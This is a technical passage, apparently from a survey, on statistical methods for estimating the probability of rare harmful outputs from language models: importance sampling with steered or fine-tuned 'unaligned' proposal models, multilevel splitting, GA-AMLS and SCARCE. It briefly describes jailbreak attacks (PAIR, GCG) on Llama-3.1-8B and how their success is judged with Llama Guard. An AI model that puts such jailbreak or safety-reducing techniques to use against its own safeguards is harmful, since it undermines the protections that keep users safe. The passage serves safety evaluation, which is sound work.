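Real proposals fall short of the ideal in two ways, which Yang and colleagues separate in a formula for the variance. Let $r$ be the chance that a rollout from the proposal is harmful, and let $D$ be the variance of the weights among its harmful rollouts, divided by their squared mean. Then

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right].$$

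The term $(1-r)/r$ is the error of naive sampling for an event with probability $r$, and it shrinks as the proposal produces harm more often. $D/r$ depends on how evenly the proposal amplifies the harmful rollouts, and it is zero if the proposal makes them all more likely by the same factor, as in the example above.

### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

A proposal can produce harm often and still give bad estimates if it produces one kind of harm too rarely, a problem called *under-coverage*. Suppose the tested model answers the request directly 6 times in 100,000 and writes a story containing the same harmful content 4 times in 100,000, so the harm probability is again 1 in 10,000. The proposal answers directly half the time but writes the story only once in 100,000 rollouts.

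A direct answer has a weight of $0.00006/0.5 = 0.00012$, and a story has a weight of $0.00004/0.00001 = 4$. In 1,000 rollouts from the proposal, the evaluator will see about 500 direct answers and, 99% of the time, no story. The estimate is then about 0.00006, which is 40% too low. In nearly all the remaining cases one story appears, adds $4/1{,}000$ to the estimate and brings it to about 0.00406, forty times the true value. The average over many repetitions is

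$$0.99 \times 0.00006 + 0.01 \times 0.00406 = 0.0001,$$

which is correct, but an evaluator normally runs the estimate once.

The low estimates also look precise. With 500 harmful rollouts of equal weight, the evaluator would calculate a relative error of about 3% and a 95% interval from 0.000056 to 0.000064, which is well below the true value. The true relative error, counting the rare runs that contain a story, is 400%. Naive sampling with 1,000 rollouts has a relative error of 316%, so the proposal is worse than naive sampling by this measure.

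Drawing some rollouts from the tested model itself is a partial safeguard. If a fraction $\alpha$ of all rollouts come from it, no weight can exceed $1/\alpha$, and the variance is at most about $1/\alpha$ times that of naive sampling. But a small share of a small budget is still unlikely to include the story, which the tested model writes only once every 25,000 rollouts.

### Effective sample size

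The usual check on an importance-sampling estimate is the *effective sample size*,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of samples, $n$, when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 when a single weight dominates. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates it to the mismatch between the sampling and target distributions and treats a low value as a warning that the estimate may need more samples. Practitioners often interpret it as the number of ordinary samples that would give an equally precise estimate. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that its derivation relies on so many assumptions and approximations that the formula is hard to defend even as a rough estimate of that number.

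A high effective sample size does not prove that the estimate is good. In the example, the effective sample size computed from all 1,000 rollouts is about 500 whether or not a story appears, because the 500 harmless rollouts, with weights of about 2, dominate both sums. If an evaluator computes it from the harmful rollouts alone, it is 500, the maximum, in the 99% of runs without a story, and drops to about 1 if a story appears. This check can therefore detect a missed kind of failure only after the proposal happens to produce an example of it.

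More elaborate checks based on the same rollouts have the same problem. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) examines the common rule of stopping once the estimated variance is small. It proves that, however different the two distributions are, sampling will with high probability stop by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance. An evaluator needs outside evidence, such as a large naive run or a second proposal built in another way. In the example, 100,000 naive rollouts would contain about four stories and reveal the problem.

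### Why long rollouts are harder

A language model generates a rollout one token at a time, so the weight of the whole rollout is a product of one ratio per token:

$$w(x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{P(x_\ell \mid x_1,\dots,x_{\ell-1})}{Q(x_\ell \mid x_1,\dots,x_{\ell-1})}.$$

Small differences therefore compound. If the ratios at different tokens are independent, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean square of each ratio is 1.01. The mean square of the weight over $L$ tokens is then $1.01^L$, and the effective sample size of $n$ rollouts is roughly $n/1.01^L$. At 100 tokens, the effective sample size is about 37% of $n$. At 1,000 tokens, it takes about 21,000 rollouts to get an effective sample size of one.

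*Importance Sampling* (2015) gives the general relationship between the number of samples required and how far the proposal is from the tested distribution. The number grows in proportion to their chi-square divergence, which is based on the squared weights, and exponentially with their *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. KL divergence adds up over tokens, so a proposal that differs by a constant amount at every token needs exponentially more rollouts as the outputs get longer. A usable proposal therefore has to change the model in only a few places, or by very little.

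### First tests on language models

Wu and Hilton (2024) extended the problem from image classifiers to language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe in the worst case.

The models in these experiments always chose the most probable next token, so the randomness came only from the prompt. The event to be estimated was a random input making the model choose a particular target token. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or words drawn at random by their frequency in English text. The models had only one, two or four layers, so the team could run each on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) inputs per distribution to establish the true probabilities. They then chose target tokens, usually 256 per distribution,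 with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and allowed each estimation method about $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls. With that budget, naive sampling would usually turn up no examples of a given target token.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. One adjusted each position in the input separately, favouring tokens that, according to the model's gradients, made the target more likely. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could find tokens that mattered only in combination.

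The other two methods used *activation extrapolation*, which needs no example of the event. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's final internal activations on 65,536 ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts. It assumes the parts are independent, pairs every first part with every second part, and counts how many of the 4.3 billion combinations would produce the target token. The other, simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

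The table gives each method's average loss. The loss is 0 for an exact estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (stands in for naive sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
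| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on average at every model size, and its random-walk version did better than the other on the larger models. But the ranking varied with the inputs. On Spanish text, recombining activations beat the random walk for all three models. The scores also overstate how well every method would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. An evaluator who doesn't know those probabilities cannot make that adjustment.

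Importance sampling has to find examples of the event, which is sometimes infeasible. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. This is why ARC remained more interested in extrapolation despite the results. When Wu and Hilton used many more samples with the recombination method, it improved at first, then levelled off, still behind importance sampling, because the two parts of the activations it recombines are not really independent.

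Wu and Hilton also connect the problem to red teaming, arguing that any automated search for harmful inputs can supply a proposal distribution, as long as the evaluator can compute the importance weights. A human tester's attempts don't meet this condition, because nobody can say how probable each one was. ARC acknowledges that single-token events are unrealistic, because a developer could block the token.

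### A less safe variant as the proposal

Angell and colleagues studied whole answers instead of single tokens, and sampled random rollouts on a fixed prompt instead of random prompts. Their proposal is the tested model with its internal activations shifted while it runs (*activation steering*) so that it refuses less often. Steering requires no retraining, and its strength can be adjusted. Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often, but it also moves the proposal further from the tested model and makes the weights more uneven.

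*Mixing* brings the proposal closer to the tested model by averaging the next-token probabilities of the steered and original models at every step. If the original gets a share $\alpha$, the ratio for a single token cannot exceed $1/\alpha$. This ensures that the support condition holds, but the cap on the weight of a rollout of $L$ tokens is $1/\alpha^L$, which is much looser than the cap from mixing whole rollouts. With equal shares and 100 tokens, it is about $10^{30}$.

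*Switching* uses the steered model for the first few tokens and the original model for the rest. After the switch, both probabilities in the ratio are the same, so the remaining tokens don't affect the weight. This suits refusals, which often begin in the opening words. In the fake-passport example, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal starts with "I can't provide" and the harmful answer starts with "I can provide". Once the harmful answer has begun this way, the original model can often finish it without steering. Switching would help less with an agent that works normally for an hour before doing something harmful.

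The steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point have to be chosen together. The team used the *cross-entropy method*, which looks for the member of a family of proposals closest to the ideal one. They generated trial rollouts with randomly chosen settings, whose combined distribution is $Q_{\text{rand}}$, and then picked the settings $\phi$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q_{\text{rand}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)\,\log Q_\phi(x_i).$$

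Only harmful rollouts count in this sum, and those that the tested model is more likely to produce count for more. The best settings make these rollouts most probable. To score new settings, the evaluator only has to recompute the probabilities of the rollouts already drawn. But if none of the trial settings produces a certain kind of failure, that failure cannot influence the choice of settings.

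The team selected the proposal's settings on 10% of the 313 StrongREJECT prompts, then used the same proposal for all 313. At 500 rollouts per prompt, this proposal had lower error than the fixed steering strengths it was compared with, for every model tested.

#### How well the estimates agree

The main test compared 1,000 rollouts per prompt from the proposal with 10,000 naive rollouts, and the two estimates matched for most prompts. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer rollouts overall, and that 500 rollouts can estimate harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 naive rollouts would include no harmful responses 95% of the time. Choosing the proposal takes extra rollouts, but only once for a whole set of prompts.

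Importance sampling also worked on innocent prompts, for measuring sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). On 20 leading questions for each behaviour, it was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

Agreement was poorer for some prompts, and the paper suggests that noise in the naive estimates is part of the reason where harm is very rare. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the naive run would produce one harmful answer on average, and observing one is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Agreement with such a noisy estimate is therefore only weak evidence that the new method is accurate, and a disagreement may be due to the noise.

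The comparison also leaves out prompts with no harmful answer in the naive run. For Olmo-3-7B, this excludes 82% of the prompts and leaves only 56. The omission can make accurate importance-sampling estimates look too low. For example, a prompt with a harm probability of 1 in 100,000 enters the comparison only if it happens to produce a harmful answer in the naive run. The naive estimate is then at least ten times too high, so a correct importance-sampling estimate appears at least ten times too low.

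There is therefore little evidence to support individual estimates below about 1 in 10,000. No naive run of this size could confirm the estimate of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for Phi-4 on the request about gender. For the same request, the method estimated exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B because the proposal produced no harmful answers. The true rate may be tiny, or the proposal may have missed the kinds of harmful answers this model gives.

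Angell and colleagues obtained an independent check by rewording the prompts. Another model wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and the team estimated the harm probability of each paraphrase. Running 10,000 naive rollouts on each of the 7,725 paraphrases would take 77 million rollouts per model, while running 500 from the proposal distribution takes 3.9 million. Paraphrasing often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4 on the gender request, one paraphrase raised the estimate 300-million-fold, to 0.0015.

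The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate, so the team then ran the tested models directly on the worst paraphrases. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 naive rollouts each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst paraphrases. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%. The method therefore did find more dangerous prompts. The result also means that a very small harm probability for one phrasing shows little about others, since a user who words the same request differently may face a very different risk.

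### Training the proposal with Iterative Unalignment

Steering needs examples of the target behaviour, and the cross-entropy method needs harmful rollouts to learn from. An evaluator may have neither if the event has a probability of one in a billion. *Iterative Unalignment*, Yang and colleagues' method, needs no example of the event. It trains the proposal by adjusting the weights of a copy of the tested model.

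The method defines the event separately from the training signal. The event is a yes-or-no property of the rollout. The training signal, or *surrogate*, is a continuous score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. For example, if the event is the appearance of a certain word, the surrogate is the word's average log-probability under the proposal across steps. This score can guide training even if the word never appears in any rollout.

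The surrogate can be broader than the event. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that first gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate that rewards only the delete command would also favour attempts without permission, which the judge would discard. This wastes rollouts, whereas a surrogate that misses some ways of failing causes under-coverage. In a small experiment, they used a proposal trained to produce the word "connect" to estimate the probabilities of different events. The error was lowest when the event was exactly the appearance of that word, and it grew when other words also counted or when further words were required.

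#### The divergence penalty

Training on the surrogate alone tends to produce a proposal that reaches the event in a few favourite ways. To prevent this, the method subtracts a penalty for moving away from the tested model. The proposal is trained to maximise the average of

$$S(x) - \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{u} Q(u \mid x_{<\ell})\,\log\frac{Q(u \mid x_{<\ell})}{P(u \mid x_{<\ell})},$$

where $S$ is the surrogate, $x_{<\ell}$ is the text before position $\ell$, and $u$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The penalty is the KL divergence from the tested model to the proposal, averaged over the proposal's own rollouts, which statisticians call the *reverse* direction.

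Reverse KL is a more practical penalty than $D$, the quantity in the variance formula, because it depends mainly on rollouts the proposal produces often, so a normal batch measures it well. The rollouts that contribute most to $D$ are ones the proposal hardly ever produces. A batch usually misses them, so the measured value of $D$ is least reliable when coverage is worst. The drawback of penalising reverse KL is that it limits how strongly the proposal can concentrate on the failures it has found, without leading it to others.

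Yang and colleagues also tried measuring the penalty on the tested model's rollouts, but this failed because those rollouts almost never contain the event. Applying the penalty only to rollouts that contain the event also failed, because there were none early in training, so the penalty was zero.

The method adjusts the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, during training, because the proposal collapses onto a few outputs if the penalty is too weak and the event stays rare if it is too strong. Whenever the effective sample size falls below a target, $\lambda$ rises. Until a tenth of the rollouts in a batch contain the event, the effective sample size is computed from all rollouts and the target is 0.5% of the batch size. After that, it is computed only from rollouts containing the event, and the target is 10% of their number. Yang and colleagues caution that this feedback is coarse, because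 the effective sample size can stay high while the proposal misses an important kind of failure. After training, they draw fresh rollouts from the finished proposal and apply the standard estimator.

#### Results on verifiable events

To check estimates near one in a billion, the team needed events whose probabilities they could compute accurately. The main test was whether a given token appears in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens of a story. They found the true probability of these *token-presence* events from ordinary rollouts by adding up the token's chance at each step until it first appeared. With about a million rollouts, the relative error was 0.74% for the rarest 50-token event, which has a probability of $4 \times 10^{-9}$.

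The models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with 2.6 billion. Efficiency here means how little computing a method needed for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a given distance of the truth, usually a factor of ten. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, Iterative Unalignment was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling at every length and accuracy shown, including the computing used for training. For 50-token outputs and factor-of-ten accuracy, it needed 1,103 rollouts after training, compared with 92 million for naive sampling. Its total computing time was 37 minutes on one GPU, compared with about 25 days for naive sampling.

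The gain grows as the event becomes rarer. Across the 80 combinations of model, length and token with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the median gain was 5,670-fold for estimates accurate to within a factor of ten. This standard is loose, but for an event this rare, knowing the order of magnitude may be enough to decide whether to act. With 128 rollouts after training, 95% of estimates for the GPT-2 events were within about a factor of 15 of the true value.

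The gains were much smaller for events that require three words in a ten-token output, and for more common events the training used more compute than it saved.

| Event (GPT-2 Small) | Probability | Naive rollouts | Rollouts after training | Efficiency gain, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "people", in order | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42× |
| "a", "the", "king", in order | 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4× |
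| "the", "was", "connect", in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35× |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 1 in 269,000 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11× |

Angell and colleagues report savings for events with a probability of around 1 in 10,000, but at that rate, training a proposal for a single event was slower than naive sampling. Events that allow any order were harder than ordered ones because the proposal has to cover every ordering. Covering every kind of harm is a larger version of the same problem.

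The test closest to a harm evaluation used a simple profanity classifier as the judge. At the strictest setting on GPT-2, estimating the rate to within a factor of ten took 64 rollouts from a trained proposal, compared with 34,858 from naive sampling. But at the speeds reported for ten-token outputs, the naive rollouts would take about 160 seconds, less than the 213 seconds needed to train a token-presence proposal.

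Other methods did worse on the rarest events. Versions that trained only a steering vector or an offset to the output scores lost more of their advantage as the required accuracy increased. Training on the highest-scoring rollouts concentrated the proposal on them, which led to severe underestimates of the probability. A method based on random walks through outputs worked for more common events but found no examples in the three tests where the event's probability was below $10^{-5}$.

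None of these tests involved harmful behaviour, and no output was longer than 50 tokens. Each event also had an obvious surrogate, because the model already computes the probability of a word. Behaviours such as helping with fraud or concealing a mistake from the user have no ready-made score, and an evaluator who builds one could easily leave out some of the ways the harm occurs. Yang and colleagues name better surrogates and more realistic tests with known probabilities as the next steps.

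### Access to the model

Unlike naive sampling, importance sampling needs the probability that the tested model gives to every token of each harmful rollout, under the sampling settings being evaluated. An outside evaluator who receives only text through an online service doesn't have these probabilities and so can't compute the importance weights.

The published methods require deep access to the model. Angell and colleagues' method uses the model's weights to steer its activations. Yang and colleagues' method involves training a copy of the model and comparing complete next-token distributions, and Wu and Hilton's importance-sampling methods use gradients. For now, these methods are mainly for developers, evaluators with deep access, and anyone studying open-weight models. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposal distributions might require only starting the model's answer for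 it and seeing its output probabilities.

For a reasoning model, the weight must also include the reasoning that came before the final answer, even if the judge reads only the answer, so the evaluator needs the full reasoning text and its probabilities. In a conversation, the user's replies cancel out of the weight if the same simulated user talks to both models, which leaves only the tokens the model wrote. An agent can still write tens of thousands of tokens in one run, and Angell and colleagues have so far tested their method only on single answers from models that don't reason first.

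## How does multilevel splitting reach a rare failure in steps?

Importance sampling needs an altered model that produces the harm often, which is hard to build if nobody has seen the harm. *Multilevel splitting* uses the original model. It needs a score for how close each rollout came to harm, and it sets a series of intermediate thresholds on that score, or *levels*, each fairly easy to reach from the one below. Kahn and Harris published the idea in 1951 for simulations of particle transmission. Engineers use a closely related method, *subset simulation*, to estimate the chance of structural failure.

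### A product of larger probabilities

Suppose every rollout $x$ has a score $s(x)$ and is harmful exactly when the score reaches a final level $L_K$. The evaluator places other levels below it, $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$. A rollout that reaches one level has also reached all the lower ones, so the harm probability factorises:

$$p = P(s \ge L_1)\,\prod_{k=2}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

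If each of five factors is 0.1, their product is $10^{-5}$. An evaluator can measure a probability of 0.1 with a few hundred rollouts, so five such measurements could replace one very long search. But every factor after the first must be measured on rollouts that have already reached the level below, and the evaluator can't sample those directly from the model. Splitting obtains them by copying the rollouts that reached that level and varying the copies.

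### The algorithm

*Adaptive* multilevel splitting chooses the levels as it runs. A common version keeps the top tenth of the rollouts each time:

1. Draw $N$ rollouts from the model and score them.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth of the rollouts reach.
3. Discard the rollouts below that level, and multiply the running estimate (which starts at 1) by the fraction that survived.
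4. Copy survivors at random until there are $N$ rollouts again.
5. Vary each copy with a Markov chain that keeps it at or above the level.
6. Score the new rollouts and return to step 2. Once a tenth or more of them reach $L_K$, use $L_K$ as the level, multiply by the fraction that reach it, and stop.

If each of the first four rounds keeps a tenth of its rollouts and 30% of the rollouts in the fifth reach the final level, the estimated failure probability is $0.1^4 \times 0.3$, or $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

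The Markov chain in step 5 is a sequence of small random changes. At each move, the algorithm proposes a new version $x'$ of the current rollout $x$ and rejects it if its score falls below the level. Otherwise, it accepts the new version with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(x')\,g(x \mid x')}{P(x)\,g(x' \mid x)}\right),$$

where $P$ is the model's probability for a rollout and $g(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ from $x$. This is the *Metropolis–Hastings* rule. After enough moves, each copy is a fair draw from the rollouts the model would produce at or above the level.

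For text, a natural proposal is to cut the rollout at a random point and let the model write a new ending. If the old and new versions are equally long, the fraction above equals 1, because the model proposes each ending with the same probability as in normal sampling. The algorithm then accepts any new ending that keeps the score high enough.

### What the steps cost

In the ideal case, the $N$ rollouts at each level are independent, and each level estimates a probability of 0.1 with a squared relative error of $0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N$. When independent estimates are multiplied, their squared relative errors approximately add, so five levels give $45/N$. A relative error of 10% requires $45/N = 0.01$, or $N = 4{,}500$ rollouts per level and 22,500 in total. Naive sampling needs about 10 million rollouts for the same precision at $p = 10^{-5}$.

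This calculation leaves out the Markov chain moves. Each move requires generating and scoring a new version, and each copy may need many moves. The last column of the table includes 100 moves per copy, still assuming that the resulting rollouts are independent.

| Harm probability | Levels | Samples per level | Samples in total | Naive samples | Splitting, with 100 moves per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
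| $10^{-3}$ | 3 | 2,700 | 8,100 | 100,000 | 540,000 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 5 | 4,500 | 22,500 | 10 million | 1.8 million |
| $10^{-7}$ | 7 | 6,300 | 44,100 | 1 billion | 3.8 million |
| $10^{-9}$ | 9 | 8,100 | 72,900 | 100 billion | 6.5 million |

With 100 moves, the saving at $10^{-5}$ falls from 444-fold to between five- and sixfold, and at $10^{-3}$ splitting needs a larger budget than naive sampling. With 1,000 moves, it needs a larger budget at $10^{-5}$ too. The advantage returns for rarer events, because the budget for splitting grows with the number of levels, while the budget for naive sampling grows tenfold with each level.

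The 4,500 rollouts at each new level descend from only 450 survivors, and after too few moves they are still near-copies that add little new information. If the chain never moved, the algorithm would end up with 4,500 copies of the best rollout in the original batch and would probably never reach the harm.

### Discarded rollouts and lost failures

In the ideal case, discarding nine rollouts in ten doesn't bias the estimate. A harmful rollout scores above every level, so none of the discarded rollouts was harmful. They are still included in the estimate, because the surviving fraction is a fraction of all $N$. The survivors are a fair sample of what the model produces above the level, which is all that the next factor requires. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset proved in 2015 that the estimate is right on average if the chain samples perfectly at each level and the score varies continuously.

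A single run can still miss an entire kind of harm. Suppose harm occurs once in 100,000 rollouts, half the time as a direct answer and half the time as a story with the same content. Direct answers have many near misses, such as refusals that give away a detail, and these get intermediate scores. Harmless stories score as low as other harmless text, so the only stories that pass the first level are the harmful ones, which make up 5 rollouts in a million.

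The first 4,500 rollouts include a harmful story only 2.2% of the time. In the other runs, all the survivors are progressing toward a direct answer. The chain could turn one into a harmful story only by making the whole change in one move, because it rejects every harmless story in between. The estimate therefore settles at about $5 \times 10^{-6}$, half the true value. When the first batch includes a harmful story, that story survives every round and adds about $1/4{,}500$ to the estimate, which makes it about 23 times the true value. These rare overestimates keep the average across runs correct, as they did for a proposal with under-coverage. Repeating the run may not reveal the problem, since ten runs would all miss the stories 80% of the time.

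Yang and colleagues saw diversity collapse in this way when they tried *twisted sequential Monte Carlo*, which scores unfinished rollouts, copies the promising ones and lets the model continue them. They scored rollouts by using short look-ahead continuations to measure how likely a target word was to come next. After repeated copying, the remaining rollouts descended from a few high-scoring openings. On ten events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-6}$, the method was on average 0.87 times as efficient as naive sampling. With an agent, the method could similarly drop a run that looks ordinary for an hour but would go wrong in the last minute.

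### From particles to neural networks

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) brought adaptive splitting to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. Formal verification researchers had been asking whether any input in a given region could make a network break a stated rule. Webb and colleagues estimated what proportion of the inputs in that region would do so.

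Image classifiers suit splitting because their outputs provide a natural score for how close they are to a mistake. A classifier gives every possible label a number and picks the label with the highest. The score is the highest number among the wrong labels minus the number for the right one, so it rises smoothly as the classifier approaches a mistake and reaches zero when it makes one. Images are also easy to vary slightly by adding noise to the pixels.

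The main test checked 500 rules about the behaviour of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that 172 of the rules could be broken and 328 could not. Splitting, with 10,000 samples per level and 1,000 chain moves per copy, found violations of all 172 and none of the others. Naive sampling missed eight of the rarest violations even with 10 billion samples, and took about three minutes per rule, compared with about three seconds for splitting. Where violations were common enough for naive sampling to measure, the two methods' estimates agreed.

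Some rules can't be broken, so the algorithm needs a stopping condition. Otherwise it would keep setting levels closer to zero without ever reaching it. Webb and colleagues stop and report zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. In one experiment the minimum was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$, which is too small to check by naive sampling.

In theory, keeping a larger share of the samples at each level reduces the variance, but in the experiments it biased the estimates, and keeping a tenth worked well. Larger inputs and rarer failures needed more chain moves. Only 300 samples per level were feasible for the largest network, an image classifier with about two million parameters, yet the estimates matched naive runs of five million samples where those could be done. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, and the naive runs took about an hour.

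### Yes-or-no outcomes

Splitting doesn't work if the judge reports only whether a rollout was harmful, as judges often do. If 99.99% of rollouts are harmless and score 0, the score that the top tenth reach is also 0, so no rollout falls below it and the algorithm makes no progress. A judge that grades on a scale helps only if its grades vary among harmless rollouts.

Yang and colleagues consider two ways to construct a finer score. The first is to compute the probability that an unfinished rollout will end in harm. This would be the perfect score, but computing it is as impractical here as it was for the ideal proposal. The second is to train another model to predict harm from past rollouts. Harmful examples appear once in every $1/p$ rollouts, so collecting the training data is as hard as the original problem. The predictor would also have to rank harmless rollouts by how close they came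 to harm, and yes-or-no labels don't contain that information.

An evaluator can write a score by hand for a particular failure. If an agent might delete a company's data, the score could give one point for finding the files, another for gaining permission to change them and a third for issuing the command. But an agent that already has permission and deletes everything with a faulty clean-up script would gain almost no points until the data was gone, so the score would guide the search towards the route its author imagined. Copying an agent's run partway through also means restoring the files, accounts and web pages to their state at that point, which may be impossible outside a sandbox.

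### Splitting on a model's activations

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) presents *GA-AMLS* (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), which applies splitting to the activations just before the model picks its next word. The method varies activations instead of text because activations are lists of numbers that can change by any small amount, whereas changing one word of a prompt can change the model's output abruptly or not at all.

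It estimates the same quantity as Wu and Hilton's methods, the chance that a random input makes a small model choose a particular token. The evaluator runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the final activations and rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. The evaluator then fits a Student-t distribution, which allows more extreme values than a bell curve, to each coordinate. Splitting starts from samples of this distribution. The score is the target token's output value minus the highest value of any other token, so it reaches zero when the model would choose the target. Each chain move follows the slope of the fitted distribution, which keeps the samples close to typical activations, and adds random noise. Scoring a move uses only the last step of the model's computation, so it takes far less compute than a full run.

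The result is a probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the distribution of real activations. Running the chain longer does not remove this *prior mismatch*. The fitted distribution treats the coordinates as independent, although extreme values may occur together. The sampler can also reach activations that no input would produce. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, mostly on strings of hexadecimal characters, to a poor fit in the tails, after checks suggested that a shortage of chain moves was not the main cause.

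GA-AMLS had mixed results against the older methods. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens without the adjustment that Wu and Hilton made using known true probabilities, so the strongest alternative to GA-AMLS was their method of recombining activations. GA-AMLS had lower squared error on a logarithmic scale on all three models. On a second roughly symmetric measure, it did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. The activation method did better on measures that penalize underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate. GA-AMLS was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token, and it took more computing.

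An evaluator who would rather raise a false alarm than miss a danger might therefore prefer the less accurate method. Neither method is ready for real safety tests, because the results for both come from Wu and Hilton's small models and single-token events. For the rarest events, the "true" probabilities are themselves estimates based on about four occurrences in 4.3 billion samples, so they have an error of nearly 50%.

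### Learning the score

SCARCE, the system from Wang and colleagues, learns its score from labelled examples. A neural network converts each sample into an *embedding*, a list of numbers representing it, and SCARCE scores the embedding by its position relative to the embeddings of known failures. Subset simulation then proceeds as usual.

On handwritten digits with added noise, SCARCE estimated an average misclassification rate of about 0.40%, the same as the naive reference. Standard subset simulation, with settings from earlier work, gave 0.96%. The experiment tested the score more than efficiency, since SCARCE used about 660,000 evaluations per image and the naive reference used a million.

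For jailbreaks, the team attacked Llama-3.1-8B with PAIR, an automated method in which another language model repeatedly rewrites a request based on the target's answers. The team used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the answers and produce the embeddings. The best score was an embedding's position along the direction in which the embeddings vary most.

#### Correcting for precision and recall

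A high score is not the same thing as a jailbreak, so SCARCE estimates the probability of a high score and then converts it. Let $A$ be the event that the score exceeds a threshold and $T$ a true jailbreak. The *precision*, $P(T \mid A)$, is the share of high-scoring answers that are jailbreaks. The *recall*, $P(A \mid T)$, is the share of jailbreaks that score high. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(T) = P(A)\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

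Suppose splitting gives an estimate that 2 in 10,000 answers score above the threshold. If half of these are jailbreaks and a quarter of all jailbreaks score that high, the harm rate is $0.0002 \times 0.5/0.25$, or 4 in 10,000.

Precision and recall are measured on labelled examples, so they hold only for populations like the one the examples came from. Wang and colleagues tested this with answers to a second kind of attack, GCG, which adds optimised strings of characters to a request. The correction from the PAIR attacks gave an estimate about 42% too low. Recomputing precision and recall on the GCG answers cut the error to 2.93%, but this required labelled jailbreaks of the new kind. The recall figure can't account for kinds of failure that are missing from the labelled examples.

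Harmless traffic causes another error. When one user in a thousand is an attacker, harmless answers outnumber answers to attackers by 999 to 1. If a harmless answer is a thousandth as likely as an answer to an attacker to pass the threshold, the estimate roughly doubles.

The accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on the choice of score. The score that did best on handwritten digits gave estimates that were off by a factor of about forty, on average, when the team applied it to jailbreaks. Another that had done well on digits had an average error of 56.6% on jailbreaks, and its typical estimate stayed at about 0.7 of the reference whether the team used 20,000 samples or 500,000. Without a reference, an evaluator would have to choose a score by how well it separates known failures from normal answers. The measure of separation that Wang and colleagues recommend ranked their six types of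 score in nearly the right order, but six is a small number to generalise from.

#### How much the 2.6% error shows

The best score had a relative error of 2.6%, averaged over five stages of the attack and over shares of attackers from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. This error is measured against reference probabilities that were uncertain by ±27.9% on average, so SCARCE's estimates could be much further from the true rates.

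The correction may also explain some of the agreement. On any fixed set of labelled answers, multiplying the share of high scores by precision and dividing by recall gives exactly the share of jailbreaks, even if the score predicts jailbreaks poorly. An estimate calibrated on the same kind of data as its reference should therefore be close to that reference.

The jailbreaks in this test were not rare, either. PAIR succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases, and the overall rate was small only because the team multiplied PAIR's success rate by an assumed share of attackers. An evaluator who accepts that multiplication can measure the attack's success rate to within 10% using 300 to 1,900 naive rollouts. A single SCARCE estimate with the best score took about 0.3 seconds, far too little time to generate thousands of new answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many rollouts the method would save on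 a model that rarely fails.

#### A bound in one direction

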